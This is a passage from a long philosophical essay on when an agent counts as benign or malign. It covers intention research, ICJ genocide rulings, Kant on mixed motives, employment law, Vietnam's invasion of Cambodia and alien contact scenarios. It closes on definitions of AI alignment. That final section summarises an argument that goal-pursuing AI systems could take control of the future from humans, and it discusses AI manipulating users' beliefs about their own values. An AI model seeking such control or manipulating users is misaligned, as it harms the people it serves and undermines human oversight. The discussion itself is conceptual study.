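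Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar difference with a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers to take a hill and doesn't care whether this moves them into or out of the line of fire.

The result has held up well. Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018, gave the chairman's story to nearly 8,000 people in many countries. They rated their agreement that he acted intentionally on a seven-point scale, and the average was about 5.3 when he caused harm and 2.2 when he helped.

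None of the three definitions predicts this difference. The chairman would start the programme even if its effect on the environment were going to happen anyway, so he intended neither the harm nor the benefit by the tests of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and of Ward and colleagues. He intended both by Ashton's definition of implicit aim, since each was less likely if he didn't start the programme.

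If a bad effect by itself makes people more willing to conclude that it was intended, then using that intention to justify the label "malign" is circular. Suppose the deaths in the water case are so terrible that a juror decides the agent meant to kill the 50, and the juror then calls the agent malign because it meant to kill them. The juror has counted the deaths twice without learning anything more about the agent.

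Whether this happens depends on why people answer as they do. Some philosophers think that blame distorts their judgement. Others, including Fred Adams and Annie Steadman, think that people call the harm intentional mainly to convey that the chairman is to blame, since "he didn't do it intentionally" sounds like an excuse. Far fewer people agree that he had the *intention* of harming the environment, which suggests that they use *intentionally* for something other than describing his intention.

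Edouard Machery suggests that people think the chairman knowingly accepted the harm in return for profit. In his experiment, a customer orders the largest smoothie in a shop and doesn't care that it costs a dollar more than usual, or that it comes in a commemorative cup. Nearly everyone thought he paid the extra dollar intentionally, but fewer than half thought he got the cup intentionally. Nothing in the story is immoral, so moral disapproval can't be the whole explanation. Richard Holton proposes instead that we break a norm intentionally whenever we knowingly break it, but comply with one intentionally only if it guides us.

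Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo offer the explanation most favourable to ordinary judgement. Breaking a norm reveals more about a person than complying with it, because people comply for many reasons. In Bayesian terms, a chairman's decision to go ahead is evidence with a large likelihood ratio if he had a strong reason to stop, and almost no evidence if nothing counted against it. If this is right, the reasoning need not be circular, because the harm is evidence of indifference. But both stories already tell readers that the chairman is indifferent, so it isn't obvious what more they could learn from the harm.

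An observer can guard against this circular reasoning without deciding between these theories. Before calling a bad effect intended, they can ask how often agents who didn't intend it would have caused it. The badness of the effect matters to that question only where it would have given a well-meaning agent a reason to stop.

### Genocidal intent

Judges at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, have to infer intention in cases as serious as genocide. The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as certain acts, such as killing, committed with the intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. According to The Standard's *The Gambia versus Myanmar and the nature of genocidal intent to destroy*, the dominant interpretation of "destroy" is physical or biological destruction. Under that interpretation,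 an army that wants only to drive a group away doesn't have the required intent, even if it kills many people in doing so.

Governments rarely write down an intention to commit genocide, so the International Court of Justice accepts proof from a pattern of conduct. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), it required a pattern that could only point to genocidal intent. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), it required that intent to be the only inference one could reasonably draw. The word "reasonably" matters because someone can always imagine another explanation.

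In the Bosnian case, the Court found genocidal intent in the massacre of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995, but not in the wider campaign of killings, camps and expulsions. According to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the Court did not attribute even the massacre to Serbia, and held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent it and to help punish it. In the Croatian case, the Court found that both sides had committed serious crimes but dismissed both states' genocide claims. It thought Serb forces might have wanted to drive the Croats out of the territory rather than destroy them.

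*The Gambia v. Myanmar* was the first case in which the International Court of Justice found a state responsible for committing genocide. On 25 August 2017, Rohingya insurgents attacked at least 30 security posts in Myanmar's Rakhine State, and the army began what it called clearance operations the same day. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that, in the Court's view, the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* describes The Gambia's argument that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference from the scale, nature and gravity of the attacks on the Rohingya and the choice of victims. Myanmar offered three other explanations: fighting the insurgency, driving the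 Rohingya out, and punishing them collectively.

On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled against Myanmar by nine votes to six. Evidence helps to identify an intention when it is much likelier under one explanation than under the others. An army might burn villages whether it intends to expel a group or destroy it. Attacking people who are already fleeing fits expulsion less well, because an army that wanted them gone would let them leave. *Myanmar Genocide Ruling Challenges Israel's Defence of Its War in Gaza* (2026) reports that such attacks helped the majority to infer an intention to destroy. According to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), the judges also thought that the scale and methods of the violence went beyond what an intention to punish could explain.

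The majority didn't require genocide to be Myanmar's only aim. Akin explains that a genuine military objective can coexist with genocidal intent, as long as that intent is still the only reasonable inference from the evidence as a whole. The army could have been fighting real insurgents and also trying to destroy the Rohingya.

The six dissenting judges thought that expulsion or collective punishment was still a reasonable explanation. They also objected that the majority had weakened the standard by adding up contextual material, such as discrimination, hate speech and earlier military operations. By Bayes' theorem, if five pieces of evidence are independent and each is twice as likely under an intent to destroy as under an intent to expel, together they multiply the odds of an intent to destroy by 32. If all five are signs of a single underlying hostility, they may do little more than double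 those odds, and we would also expect hostility from an army that wanted to expel people. The majority was right that weak evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only to the extent that the pieces are independent.

The Court's standard isn't a probability threshold, though. A judge might think the aim was nine times more likely to be destruction than expulsion and still regard expulsion as a reasonable explanation. She would have to reject the claim of genocide while believing it was probably true. So a failure to prove genocidal intent, as in the Croatian case, doesn't prove that the intent was absent.

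Agents can also benefit from hiding evidence. Myanmar had denied investigators access and had failed to look into matters it knew about, so the Court allowed itself "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". This meant Myanmar couldn't rely on gaps in the record that its own conduct had helped create, though Akin notes that the Court did not reverse the burden of proof.

Myanmar can't appeal the judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). Myanmar has two years to report to the Court on what it has done to make restitution, including helping refugees to return.

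### When the evidence never settles the matter

Sometimes an observer will get no further evidence, or only evidence that fits both hypotheses. The observer can then decline to call the agent benign or malign, but still act on the risk. If there is a 2% probability that the agent in the water case is a poisoner, we have no grounds for calling it one, but we can't confidently rule it out if the next reservoir serves a million people. Under the Genocide Convention, a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it knows, or should know, of a serious risk, which can be years before any court decides what the perpetrators intended.

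A second option is to make a weaker claim about the agent's mind, such as that the man with the bomb, whatever he wanted, knew the passengers would die if his plan succeeded.

The third option is to use a label that doesn't mention intention. The act in the water case killed 50 people and, compared with leaving the water untreated, prevented 950 deaths. That is true whether the probability of a poisoner is 2% or 67%. In *Croatia v. Serbia*, the Court could likewise find that both sides had killed people unlawfully without settling whether either side wanted to destroy a group. But such a label leaves out the intention, which survivors often want to know. Listeners may also supply an intention themselves, particularly when the effect is bad, if Knobe's results are any guide.

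The choice between these options depends largely on whether the agent can still be tested. If it is about to act again, or can respond to a correction, it makes sense to suspend judgement and look for evidence that would tell the hypotheses apart. If it has died or disappeared, that evidence may never come, and we may only ever be able to defend a description of its effects.

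## Mixed motives and how to weigh them

An observer who learned exactly what an agent wanted might find several motives, some more admirable than others. Suppose the agent in the water case is a chemist who sells the substance to the city at a profit. She wants to make money and to save the residents. How we should judge her seems to depend on how the two motives combined to make her act.

We can tell the combinations apart by imagining each motive removed in turn. First, suppose the city could only cover her costs, so she would make no profit. Then suppose instead that the infection had already ended and the substance was harmless but useless, so it would benefit no one else, though the city still wanted to buy it.

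| How her motives combine | Would she act without the profit? | Would she act without the benefit to others? |
|---|---|---|
| Either motive is enough alone | Yes | Yes |
| Only both together are enough | No | No |
| Concern is enough, profit is idle | Yes | No |
| Profit is enough, concern is idle | No | Yes |
| Profit moves her, concern sets a limit | No | Yes |

Philosophers call an act overdetermined when the agent had two motives and either would have been enough on its own. *Kant on Moral Worth* (Simmons 1989) gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges an inexperienced customer a fair price, both from duty and because cheating is bad for business while she has competitors. In other cases, the agent needs both motives to act. The chemist, for example, might find a night in the waterworks too unpleasant to endure for the money alone or for the residents alone. If the profit motive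 makes no difference to her decision, she is pleased to be paid but would have come anyway.

The last two rows have the same answers, so we need another question to tell them apart. Would she sell the city a profitable substance that killed more people than it saved? She would sell it if her concern were idle and refuse if it set a limit.

In the water case, each of the five chemists prevents 950 deaths on balance. But if the next city is too poor to pay, only those who would act without the profit will help it. An observer who has seen a chemist work only in cities that were both sick and rich can't tell which of the five she is, because all five would have acted in those cities.

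### Kant on hidden and impure motives

The chemist may not know their own motives either. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that experience can never show for certain that anyone has acted purely from duty. However hard we examine ourselves, he thought, we can't rule out that our real motive was self-love rather than the nobler one we credited ourselves with. Simmons adds that, for Kant, we can judge the strength of our own principles only by our actions, whereas God sees them directly.

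Kant's claim is plausible for someone in the chemist's position. If every city has paid her, she has never found out what she would do without pay. She can imagine it, but most people imagine themselves acting generously. She would learn more from turning away a city that couldn't pay than from another success, because she would then know that her concern hadn't been enough to make her help that day. Kant ruled out only certainty, though, so courts and other observers can still draw probable conclusions about motives.

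Kant also ranked bad wills in *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason*, which includes a section on the human propensity to evil. First Things' *Radical Evil* summarises the three grounds of this propensity, which Kant treated as successive degrees:

1. Frailty: we adopt the moral law as our principle but are too weak to follow it.
2. Impurity: we adopt the moral law but don't accept it as a sufficient reason by itself, and mix it with others such as self-interest.
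3. Depravity: we put other incentives above the moral law.

This ranking can contradict a ranking by effects. Suppose a frail chemist resolves to treat the water because it is her duty, but loses her nerve and leaves 1,000 people to die. An impure chemist wouldn't treat the water for duty alone, but she does it for duty and the fee together, and 950 fewer people die. Kant thinks the impure will is worse, but the residents would much rather have the impure chemist.

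One argument for Kant's order gives us reason to worry about what the impure chemist will do later, but not to think that she did worse tonight. The frail chemist knows that she has failed. Simmons describes such a person as condemning herself, like St Paul lamenting that he doesn't do what he wants to do. The impure chemist gets no such warning as long as doing her duty also pays, and she may discover how much she depends on the money only when it runs out.

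Kant thought that everyone has both moral and selfish incentives, and that whether a person is good or evil depends on which they make the condition of the other. A morally good chemist pursues profit only within the limits of duty, whereas an evil one does her duty only as long as it is profitable. Kant accepted that the evil chemist's conduct might still always conform to the moral law, in which case we couldn't tell that she was evil from any record of her effects.

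### Henson and Herman on a second sufficient motive

Kant's views on mixed motives led to a dispute about *moral worth*, the value an act has when it reflects well on the person who does it. In the *Groundwork*, a man who has always helped others from sympathy is so overcome by sorrow that he no longer feels sympathy for them. He helps anyway, from duty, and Kant writes that his action now has genuine moral worth for the first time. The poet Friedrich Schiller joked that, on this view, someone who enjoys serving his friends should first learn to despise them.

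In 1979 Richard Henson tried to defend Kant against the joke by distinguishing two models of moral worth. On the battle citation model, named after the award a soldier receives for a fight he won, an act has moral worth only if duty prevailed without help from inclination. On the fitness report model, named after a report that a soldier was ready to fight, an act has moral worth if respect for duty was present and would have been enough by itself, whatever other motives the agent had. Henson found the battle citation model in the *Groundwork* and the fitness report model in Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals*.

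Barbara Herman replied in 1981 that "enough by itself" is ambiguous. It might mean enough in the actual circumstances, but then the agent may do right only because her motives happen to agree. Isserow (2022) explains in *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive* that someone who acts rightly from duty and sympathy together may act wrongly from the same two motives when sympathy favours the wrong course. The phrase might instead mean strong enough to defeat any opposing inclination. According to *Barbara Herman and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011), Herman thought this second reading turns the fitness report back into a battle citation and confuses the worth of one act with virtue, which belongs to a whole character.

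Herman's own test is whether the agent acted on the motive of duty. This test distinguishes incentives from motives. A desire is only an incentive until the agent takes it as her reason for acting. The chemist may look forward to the money and still act from duty alone. But if the money is among her reasons, her act has no moral worth. Nicol (2000), in *The Fate of Overdetermined Actions in Barbara Herman's Analysis of the Kantian*, quotes Herman's remark that a nonmoral motive in the agent's principle of action is "disqualifying".

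To apply either test to the chemist, we have to assume her concern for the residents is a sense of duty and not just sympathy. We then need only the column about profit to apply Henson's test. The act has moral worth if either motive alone was enough or if profit played no part, since in both cases she would have come without the money. It has no moral worth if she needed both motives or if only profit moved her.

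Herman agrees about the chemist for whom profit was idle and the one who needed both motives. But she can't judge the chemist who had two sufficient motives from the table alone. One such chemist might have treated the fee as a reason to come, and another as a pleasant extra. Their answers in both columns would be the same, but Herman would say that only the second acted in a morally worthy way. An observer could in principle apply Henson's test by withdrawing the fee, but no change of that kind would show whether a chemist passes Herman's.

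*Kant on duty in the groundwork* reports Noa Latham's objection to Herman's distinction, which is that we can't make sense of an agent who has several motives for an act but is moved by only one of them. Isserow grants that a Kantian might make sense of it, because Kantians don't think of desires as causes. She still thinks Herman allows us to have kind feelings but not to act on them, and Schiller wanted to defend acting on them. Nicol draws out the odd result that a greedy shopkeeper who is fair from duty alone gets moral credit, while a kind one who is fair from both duty and kindness gets none.

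Simmons thinks Henson and Herman are both wrong to picture motives as stronger and weaker pulls. A shopkeeper's sense of duty might be enough to keep her honest if profit were not a factor, even though her actual principle is to be honest except when dishonesty is more profitable. She passes Henson's test, but she will cheat once she has a monopoly, and on Simmons's reading of Kant neither she nor her act has moral worth. To detect a chemist with the same principle in the water case, somebody would have to offer the chemist more money to leave the infection alone, because removing the fee isn't enough.

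Simmons also separates the worth of an act from the worth of the person. A mother who feeds her child out of love, but would do it from duty if her love failed, is a morally worthy person even though this act came from love. We could judge the chemist whose concern only limits what she will sell the same way. She came for profit, so her act earns no credit, but her refusal to sell anything harmful may still count in her favour as a person.

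Some Kantians go further and hold that a background concern for duty, which would stop the agent from acting wrongly, can give moral worth to acts done from love or sympathy. Isserow gives the example of Beth, who helps her friend John move house out of affection but would stay away if a disaster required her medical skills. Isserow doubts that this concern gives her help moral worth. If Beth must first judge each act permissible, duty is hardly in the background. If duty intervenes only when she is about to do wrong, it seems to contribute too little to explain why her help deserves esteem. Whether or not it earns Beth moral credit, her concern for duty helps the people she might otherwise have neglected.

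### Mixed motives in American employment law

Courts have to decide similar cases when an employer had both a lawful and an unlawful reason for a decision. Under the traditional *but-for* test, the employer is liable only if it would have decided differently without the unlawful reason. A decision can have more than one but-for cause, because the employer may have needed both reasons to make it. But if either reason alone would have been enough, neither is a but-for cause, and an employer who acted partly from prejudice avoids liability. That employer can be held liable under a *motivating-factor* test, which requires only that the unlawful reason played a part.

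The Supreme Court combined the two tests in *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). Fred Doyle, a teacher in Ohio, had made obscene gestures at pupils and had also told a radio station about his school's dress code for teachers. The school board declined to renew his contract, citing both incidents. The Constitution protected the call to the radio station but not the gestures. The Court held that Doyle first had to show the call was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The board could then win by showing that it would have let him go even without the call. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a bad teacher could make his job safer by saying something controversial.

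*Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) applied much the same scheme to sex discrimination. Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm. Partners complained that she was harsh with staff, which was a lawful reason to hesitate, but one of them also advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. The Court held that once she proved that her sex had played a motivating part, the firm could avoid liability only by proving that it would have made the same decision without considering her sex.

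Congress changed that last point in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employer now breaks the law if race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a motivating factor, even if it had other motives. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision without that factor, a court may still declare that it discriminated, order it to stop and make it pay the worker's legal fees, but may not award damages or reinstatement. The Supreme Court has kept the but-for test for age discrimination, in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), and for retaliation against workers who complain of discrimination, in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013).

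| Rule | What the worker must prove | What the employer can prove in reply | Result if the employer succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test (age, retaliation) | The decision depended on the unlawful reason | Nothing further, since the burden stays with the worker | |
| *Mt. Healthy* and *Price Waterhouse* | The unlawful reason was a motivating factor | It would have decided the same way anyway | No liability |
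| The 1991 statute | The unlawful reason was a motivating factor | It would have decided the same way anyway | Liability, but no damages or reinstatement |

The employer's defense in *Mt. Healthy* resembles Henson's test, because it succeeds if the respectable reason would have been enough on its own. The 1991 statute is closer to Herman, because it treats the mere influence of a bad reason as a fault. But it also gives the employer some credit for having had a sufficient lawful reason, so a court can recognize both that the worker suffered discrimination and that the worker would have lost the job anyway.

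### A rule that looks to effects

American law also doesn't require workers to prove a bad motive in some cases. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company in North Carolina had kept Black employees in its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other departments. When the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, the company opened those departments to anyone with a high-school diploma and adequate scores on two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because the company hadn't shown that either requirement was related to ability to do the jobs.

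Congress wrote this *disparate-impact* rule into the 1991 statute. The worker must show that a particular practice excludes a disproportionate share of a protected group. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, but the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

This rule is an outcome-relative classification in daily use, and Congress and the courts have fixed its parameters. It compares the success rates of groups, with an exception for practices that the business needs. Workers can recover lost pay, but the statute reserves compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination. A court can therefore condemn a practice without accusing anyone of prejudice. Critics object that the rule can push employers towards hiring by quota, and defenders answer that it exposes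 prejudice that nobody could prove.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which receives workers' complaints, moved to close its remaining disparate-impact cases. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring these claims themselves.

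### Vietnam in Cambodia

Writers on war have debated mixed motives in cases with far larger effects. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, ruled Cambodia from April 1975, and between 1.5 and 2 million people died under it from execution, starvation, overwork and disease. It also raided villages across the border in Vietnam. Vietnam invaded on 25 December 1978 and took the capital two weeks later, which ended Khmer Rouge rule over most of the country. Vietnam then installed a friendly government and kept troops there until 1989.

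Vietnam's reasons were largely strategic. It wanted to stop the raids and to avoid having an ally of China on its southwestern border. At the United Nations it claimed self-defence, and said that Cambodians themselves had overthrown Pol Pot. It had publicly stayed on friendly terms with his government until the end of 1977, when much of the killing had already taken place. Vietnam would therefore probably have invaded even if Cambodians had not benefited, but probably not if it had nothing to gain itself. In this it resembles the chemist who is moved by profit, and whose concern is idle or at most sets a limit.

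In *Saving Strangers* (2000), Nicholas Wheeler argues that this doesn't disqualify the invasion as humanitarian. He starts from the perspective of the victims, who had little reason to care why the killing stopped. He asks whether there was an extreme emergency and whether force was the last resort, proportionate, and likely to do good. Selfish motives matter only if they, or the means they lead the intervener to choose, undermine the good result.

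In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), published before Vietnam invaded Cambodia, Michael Walzer found no purely humanitarian interventions, only cases in which the humanitarian motive was one among several. He approved of India's war in East Pakistan in 1971 because India's various motives all led to what the Bengalis themselves wanted, and because its army then went home. By that standard, Vietnam did well when it overthrew the Khmer Rouge in January 1979, but its record worsened with every year that it stayed. Walzer later cited the invasion as an example of a neighbour ending a massacre that nobody else would end.

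Fernando Tesón, in *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* (2005), uses Mill's distinction between intention and motive. He requires an intervener to *intend* to rescue people from oppression but allows any further motive, including the intervener's own security. It isn't clear that Vietnam meets this requirement. Vietnam intended to overthrow the Khmer Rouge, because that was its means to a safe border. Whether it also intended to stop the killing depends on whether we treat the regime's fall and the end of the killing as one event or two, which is the problem of closeness again.

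Critics have attacked both positions. Alex Bellamy (2004), in *Motives, outcomes, intent and the legitimacy of humanitarian intervention*, argues that we should judge an intervention's legitimacy by its intentions, not by its motives or outcomes. Terry Nardin replied to Tesón that rescuing people from massacre is a different aim from replacing a tyrannical government. If an intention to remove a tyrant is enough, many wars of conquest could qualify. Wheeler's position is hard to apply in advance because a state deciding whether to invade doesn't yet know the outcome, though his requirement that force be *likely* to do good partly addresses this.

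Vietnam's motives seem to have affected the result most after the first weeks. A state that only wanted to rescue Cambodians might have handed the country to a neutral administration. Vietnam kept control, the Khmer Rouge regrouped near the Thai border with Chinese support, and Cambodians lived through another decade of war. The occupation may well have done harm compared with a rescue followed by a quick withdrawal, though no state was offering that.

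The result was very probably better than if nobody had invaded. If 1.7 million people died during 45 months of Khmer Rouge rule, the average was about 38,000 a month. Even at a tenth of that rate, ten more years would have killed about 450,000 people. The war and hunger that followed the invasion also killed many people, so the number saved is uncertain. A verdict on Vietnam as an agent would also have to consider that Vietnamese communists had earlier fought alongside the Khmer Rouge and helped them to power.

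### One label, a degree or separate verdicts

Chan (2025), in *The Moral Worth of Mixed Actions*, treats moral worth as a matter of degree. He weighs the total goodness of an act's motives against their total badness, and each motive's contribution depends on its object and its strength. Labelling an agent by its main motive would discard what the other motives contributed. Unlike Henson, Chan allows an act to be morally worthy even if its good motives would not have been enough to prompt it. The chemist who would not have acted without both the fee and her concern for the residents can therefore get some credit, which seems fairer than giving her none.

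Very different agents can have the same net score. Suppose we add the strengths of an agent's good motives and subtract the strengths of the bad ones. One chemist has a desire of strength 5 to save the residents and a desire of strength 4 to ruin a rival. Another has only a faint concern for the residents, of strength 1. Both score 1, but the residents can expect far more from the first chemist, and her rival has much to fear from her.

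Eichhorn (2024), in *Qualities of will and ambivalent moral worth*, argues that good and bad qualities of will don't cancel out, so someone who shows both in one act is praiseworthy and blameworthy for it at the same time. On this view, the spiteful chemist deserves praise for her concern and blame for her spite. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, lend this approach some support. They examine wrong acts and argue that more than one kind of motivation can affect an act's moral worth.

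Separate verdicts on motive and effect are also easier to defend when we know little about the agent. A net score requires the strength of every motive, which Kant doubted that even the agent could know, and an error about one motive changes the whole score. With separate verdicts, we can say that Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia was benign in its effects on Cambodians, compared with leaving the Khmer Rouge in power, and that Vietnam acted mostly for its own security. If evidence of real concern for Cambodians turned up in a Hanoi archive, we would have to revise only the verdict on motive.

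## Agents whose minds are unlike ours: extraterrestrials and AI systems

Historians who judge Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia can at least assume that Vietnam's leaders wanted things people commonly want, such as a safe border, but we can't assume this about extraterrestrials or AI systems. We may not know what an extraterrestrial or AI system wants, whether it wants anything, or whether it is one agent or many.

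### Contact with extraterrestrials

In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) sort the possible outcomes of contact into beneficial, neutral and harmful. They compare each outcome with how we would fare without contact, so an outcome is neutral if it leaves us just as well off. They don't estimate probabilities, and they warn that their long list of harmful scenarios doesn't make harm likely.

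This first division does not depend on intentions. In one of the beneficial scenarios, an invasion fails, and humanity enjoys its victory and studies the invaders' technology. The invaders mean harm but do good, like the tyrant who rescues his enemy to torture him. An invasion that killed millions of people before failing might still be harmful on balance.

Baum and colleagues consider intentions when they subdivide the three groups. Among the neutral scenarios, for example, they distinguish between extraterrestrials who hide on purpose and those we fail to notice. They divide the harmful scenarios by whether the extraterrestrials intend the harm.

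| Kind of harm | What the extraterrestrials value | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional, selfish | Only their own civilisation | They eat, enslave or attack us |
| Intentional, universalist | The same things in every civilisation, equally | They want Earth's resources for a better use, or see us as a threat to others |
| Unintentional | Anything | They bring a disease, crush us by accident or lose control of a machine |

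Some scenarios don't fit these headings. The unintentional group includes harmful messages from a malicious broadcaster. It also includes a benevolent civilisation that accidentally releases an AI, which then destroys humanity while pursuing its own objective. The AI may have intended this even though its makers didn't. Baum and colleagues think intent is presumably a property of sentience, which might mean the AI had no intentions. Yet they also mention the possible "malicious intent" of artificially intelligent space probes.

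They mostly treat a civilisation as a single agent with one dominant attribute, but admit that it might contain factions or change leaders during the encounter. Calling the whole civilisation malign could then be as misleading as calling all of humanity malign because of one government.

We can take some precautions without knowing what the extraterrestrials intend. Baum and colleagues suggest learning as much as possible about their biology while revealing little about ours. This would help us prepare for a disease that friendly visitors brought by accident, and would make it harder for hostile ones to design a weapon. However, friendly visitors might need to know about our biology to avoid infecting us.

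### A civilisation that harms us for the good of all

In this scheme, a universalist civilisation gives equal weight to whatever it values, wherever that occurs. If it values lives, it counts a human life as much as one of its own. It might still destroy us if our resources could support a larger number of its own kind. Suppose Earth supports 8 billion people, and the civilisation could use the same resources to support 100 billion of its own kind, who would live equally well. If it killed us and took the resources, there would be 92 billion more lives than before.

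The act is benign when judged by the sum of all lives and malign for humanity, and both labels are correct because they apply to different populations. But someone who leaves out beings who would not otherwise have existed would call the act malign even for the galaxy, because eight billion people lose everything and only those beings gain.

That objection doesn't apply if the civilisation attacks us to protect others that already exist. Baum and colleagues describe extraterrestrials who value civilisations, see how fast we are expanding, and fear that we will destroy others as we have destroyed many species on Earth. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that humanity will eventually wipe out 10 other civilisations. They would then expect two civilisations to be lost if they leave us alone, and only ours if they destroy us. By this count the attack is benign in expectation, but there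 is an 80% chance that it destroys a civilisation that would never have wiped out another.

Humanity is then in much the same position as the 50 residents in the water case, who die so that many more can live. Safer alternatives matter here too. If a warning would reduce the danger from 20% to 5%, the expected loss after warning us is only half a civilisation, so the attack is malign compared with a warning. Baum and colleagues think such extraterrestrials might prefer us to change our ways, but would attack if they doubted we could.

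This civilisation intends to destroy us as a means of protecting others. It has no prejudice against us, and many people would admire its ultimate aim, so it would be wrong to call it malign if that means hateful. In Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, aliens demolish Earth to make way for a hyperspace bypass, and our deaths are arguably only a side effect. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes the two cases, but humanity dies in both. "Malign in its effects on humanity" describes both civilisations accurately without implying that either hates us.

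### Malign as aiming at something bad

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines *malign* by what a system aims at. In an online exchange about building benign AI, he wrote that the word just means "actively optimizing for something bad", which is to say choosing actions that bring about as much of a bad result as possible. He excluded disasters that an AI causes through incompetence, even if it blows up the world. By this definition, the poisoner in the water case is malign, but the engineer, the factory manager and the sleepwalker are not, regardless of how many people die.

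Another participant in the exchange objected that an AI clearly isn't benign if it leads its user to false philosophical conclusions, especially about the user's own values. It might do this directly, or by letting manipulative messages from other AI systems reach the user.

Christiano replied that an AI that only lets the messages through is benign. He wrote that a window is benign too, although it won't protect you from seeing things that drive you crazy. He also counted an AI as benign if it influences how its user thinks while trying to follow the user's wishes about how to think. The user might still reach false conclusions, but people can do that without an AI. A benign AI would also try to let users put off such thinking if they preferred.

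The comparison with a window works only for the harmless sense of *benign*. An AI that lets messages through is harmless if people would have received the same messages without it. If it replaced a filter that used to stop such messages, it leaves people worse off, as they would be if someone replaced a wall with a window. The objector could also argue that the AI, unlike a window, has a duty to screen out lies, because people might reasonably expect this of an assistant that reads all their messages for them.

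In 2018 Christiano similarly defined an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Suppose an assistant buys you apples because it thinks you like them, but you prefer oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because the definition concerns its motives and not its knowledge or ability. Christiano accepted that an aligned AI might make serious mistakes, including building another AI that isn't aligned.

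An AI can be aligned with the person it serves without being benign for anyone else. If the poisoner had an AI that tried to help him kill the city's inhabitants, it would be aligned with him. Whether it would also be malign in Christiano's sense depends on whether trying to give a person what he wants counts as optimising for something bad when he wants a massacre.

### Definitions by effect

Wei Dai, commenting on the 2018 definition, thought it treated urgent problems as matters of competence rather than alignment. An AI that sincerely tries to help might still give people power faster than their moral judgement can develop, or persuade them with wrong but very convincing arguments. He pointed to a broader definition on the website Arbital, which describes alignment as the study of how to develop advanced AI so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world".

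Christiano objected that this definition of alignment might include making an AI better at predicting the world, since better predictions also lead to better outcomes. He would find a definition useless if it didn't separate alignment from ability. Rohin Shah, another commenter, thought separating motivation from competence isolates the most urgent problem, because an AI that is trying to do what we want seems much less likely to cause human extinction by mistake.

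Both sides have a point, because they use the word for different purposes. Engineers repairing an AI need to know whether its aims or its abilities are at fault, since each needs a different repair. People who have to live with the AI want to know whether it will harm them, and a well-meaning AI is as bad for them as one with bad aims that does the same damage. Christiano himself has used a description closer to Arbital's. His *AI alignment topics*, a note on research he wanted to fund, describes alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests".

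Other writers on AI also use moral words for effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term *friendly AI*, which people commonly define as AI that would have a positive effect on humanity, or at least be aligned with human interests. It doesn't have to feel friendly towards anyone. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a failed attempt to build superhuman AI *malignant* if it involves an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and *benign* if it doesn't, as when a project runs out of money.

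Bostrom's distinction is clear, but it sets a very high threshold for calling a failure malignant. An AI project that killed a million people without endangering humanity's future would be a benign failure in his sense, though hardly anyone else would call it that. The distinction suits his subject because extinction, unlike most failures, leaves no one to learn from it and try again, but it would be a poor way for a regulator to decide which products to ban.

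AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* uses *malign* for agents whose goals would be devastating for humans if they achieved them. The argument has three steps:

1. If people develop AI systems at least as capable as humans at nearly everything, some of these systems will probably pursue goals.
2. The outcomes they prefer will probably be as bad for us as extinction.
3. They will be capable enough to bring those outcomes about, or at least to take control of the future away from humans.

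None of these steps requires ill will. One example supporting the second step is an AI whose only goal is to increase a company's revenue. It might be very useful to the company for a while, but cause great harm if it gained enough power and was restrained only by laws that were still too expensive to break.

AI Impacts calls the argument suggestive but not conclusive. The AI systems that people find useful may not pursue their goals as single-mindedly as the argument assumes. Horses, for example, pursue goals to some extent, and are probably more useful than they would be if they did anything to achieve them. The argument also seems to apply to corporations, so its defenders have to explain why corporations haven't destroyed humanity.

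It is unclear whether the revenue-seeking AI is malign by Christiano's definition. It isn't malign if "something bad" means the goal as the AI represents it, since revenue isn't bad in itself, but it is if the phrase means the world that would result from pursuing that goal without limit. The second reading requires both a goal and a forecast of its effects. Unlike a definition based only on actual effects, it also explains why an AI can be malign before it has done any damage.

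### Whether AI systems have intentions

All definitions that mention aims assume that an AI system can have them. Christiano admitted that it is unclear how to apply words like *intention* and *motive* to AI. He rejected the simplest answer, that an AI wants whatever its training rewarded. Evolution favoured humans who had many descendants, but most people aren't trying to have as many as possible.

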